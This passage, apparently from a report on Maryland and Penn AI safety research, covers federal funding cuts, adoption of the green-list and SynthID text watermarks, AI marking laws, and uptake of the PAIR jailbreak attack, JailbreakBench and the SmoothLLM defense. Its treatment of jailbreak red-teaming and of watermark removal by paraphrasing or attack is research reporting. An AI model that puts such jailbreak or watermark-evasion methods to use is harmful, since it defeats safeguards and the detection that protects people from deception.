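The paper doesn't list how much each sponsor contributed. Early-career awards usually support a professor's research for several years, so the Navy and the Army didn't necessarily choose this study. But the list shows that TRAILS is only one of several sponsors, even for work by researchers at its own university. Seven of the nine sources are federal, which shows how much this research depends on the government. Penn's work has federal support too. NSF credits one of its own awards in its record of the JailbreakBench paper by Chao and colleagues.

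### Federal cuts in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the University of Maryland said in its *Statement on Federal Research Grants* that agencies had paused or canceled more than 40 of its grants and contracts, worth at least $12 million. ArcaMax reported that Jay Perman, chancellor of the state university system, put the total for the College Park campus at 60 canceled grants worth $30 million.

The cuts affected at least one leader of TRAILS, Katie Shilton, who led its work on public participation. She told The Diamondback (2025), Maryland's student newspaper, that the government had ended her grant because her work no longer fit the agency's priorities. The newspaper doesn't say that the grant was TRAILS money. Shilton is part of a team that received one of the institute's 2026 grants.

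Penn's losses were larger but mostly temporary. In March 2025, the federal government ordered researchers in seven of Penn's schools to stop work on projects worth about $175 million, according to WHYY's *Penn faculty ordered to halt $175M in federal research funding*. Penn had received around $1 billion in federal money the year before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration restores $175 million to Penn after deal reached* (2025) reported that the government was punishing the university for letting a transgender woman compete on its women's swimming team, and that it restored the money in July after Penn agreed to apologize to her teammates.

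Penn's president gave examples of halted research that ranged from hospital infections to quantum computing but did not include AI safety. The indirect effects may have mattered more, because Penn responded to the financial uncertainty by freezing hiring and admitting fewer graduate students, and graduate students did much of the work on SmoothLLM and JailbreakBench.

In 2026 the larger problem was a shortage of new grants. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that NSF's six traditional research divisions, including computing, had lost 16% of their combined budget since 2024, although the agency's total research budget was unchanged. By late June, NSF had made about half as many awards as a year earlier. Garisto (2026), in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, reported that a 43-day government shutdown had also slowed the agency's work.

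The government had already committed most of TRAILS's award, which gives it some protection that a new professor seeking a first grant lacks. The outlook for 2027 is no better. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's science adviser expects total federal research funding to fall.

### Where Maryland's watermark is in use

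Transformers, a widely used open library from the company Hugging Face, includes the green-list watermark and its detector, which is the clearest evidence that others have adopted the method. Users can set the share of green tokens and the size of the boost, and choose between the LeftHash and SelfHash schemes from the Maryland papers. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because anyone who runs an open model with the library can turn the watermark on. It doesn't show how many people do. The watermark is off by default, and someone who wants to pass AI text off as human has no reason to turn it on.

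The best-known watermark in a commercial chatbot is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses a different method called tournament sampling. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities, rather than raising the model's scores for some tokens. It then gives each candidate a random-looking score, based on a secret key and the preceding tokens, and chooses one through a knockout tournament in which higher scores win. The detector recomputes these scores for a text's tokens and checks whether they are unusually high.

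A two-candidate tournament shows the main difference. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, each token gets a score of 0 or 1, and a coin flip decides ties.

| Score of the likelier token | Score of the other token | Chance that the software writes the likelier token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 81% |
| Equal | Equal | 90% |

The average over all keys is 90%, the model's original probability. With the green list at δ = 2, the average in the same example fell to 77%. Both methods have trouble with predictable text. If one token has a probability of 99.9%, both candidates will almost always be that token, so the tournament can rarely affect which token is chosen.

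Cheng and colleagues note that SynthID-Text also works with speculative decoding, which makes a chatbot faster by having a small model draft several tokens and a larger one check them. This compatibility matters to a company that serves millions of users.

Maryland influenced SynthID-Text indirectly. The journal editorial that the University of Maryland excerpted was published alongside DeepMind's paper. It described the paper's general approach as "not new" and credited Kirchenbauer and Aaronson with earlier contributions. DeepMind's researchers also compared one version of their method with the green list. But Google chose a different way of picking tokens, so Google's use of SynthID-Text in Gemini and Anthropic's plan to use a version in Claude are not adoptions of Maryland's design.

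### Laws that require marking

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video it produces in a form that software can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The duty began to apply on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

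California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the output and offer a free public tool that detects it. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, again as far as technically feasible. The legislature passed the law in 2024 and later moved its start date from January to August 2026.

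Neither law mentions the green list or requires a particular watermark, so the laws are evidence of demand for watermarks in general, but not of Maryland's influence on lawmakers.

The Maryland research is still relevant to how regulators interpret the laws, because both standards depend on what is technically feasible. In the university's 2024 competition, the best teams removed at least 89% of the image watermarks without ruining the pictures. Nobody has shown that a watermark can survive every determined attacker, so a more realistic requirement for images is that the mark survive cropping or compression. For text, the evidence on paraphrasing suggests that even an ordinary rewrite can defeat some token-level watermarks.

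### Who uses the jailbreak research

The evidence of outside use is clearer for Penn's attack, PAIR, than for its defense. Microsoft's PyRIT, an open toolkit for testing generative AI, includes a version of PAIR. Google's Gemini 1.5 team was an early user of JailbreakBench.

JailbreakBench seems to be used less in recent evaluations of leading models, which often report the time or money needed to find a jailbreak. These measures suit strong models better than a fixed set of 100 requests. The benchmark's more lasting contribution may be its practices, such as pairing harmful requests with harmless ones and testing the judge against human labels. Other benchmarks now use similar practices, which may or may not have come from Penn's work.

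Almost all the evidence of SmoothLLM's use is academic. Several independent groups have run it, usually to compare it with another defense or to see whether a new attack could beat it, but these tests aren't deployment. According to the ASSET Center's 2023 profile, a defense by Wong and his colleagues lowered the success rate of certain jailbreaks from 80% to less than 1% "when added to ChatGPT". This was the researchers' own experiment and doesn't show that OpenAI adopted the method.

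A company would have good reasons not to use SmoothLLM, because it requires extra queries and makes ordinary answers worse. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI have described rely on trained classifiers instead.

### Former students

Maryland's methods also reached Harvard through a former student, Aounon Kumar. He worked on randomized smoothing at Maryland, then led the work on erase-and-check at Harvard, with Feizi as a co-author. Erase-and-check applies the idea behind Maryland's certified image defenses to prompts.

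Jonas Geiping helped develop the green-list watermark as a postdoctoral researcher at Maryland. He went on to lead a group that studies the safety and efficiency of machine learning at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. Mahyar Fazlyab, who was lead author on Penn's work on Lipschitz constants, became a professor at Johns Hopkins University, where he works on optimization and control.

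Alexander Robey was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon with Zico Kolter, a co-author of the randomized smoothing paper and Wong's former doctoral adviser. Robey kept working with his Penn colleagues after he left, and his interests have moved far from image classifiers to robots, the subject of their 2026 papers. PAIR's lead author, Patrick Chao, may now work at OpenAI, whose models the attack was designed to test. A Patrick Chao of OpenAI signed the public statement by AI company employees, but it is not certain that he is the same person.
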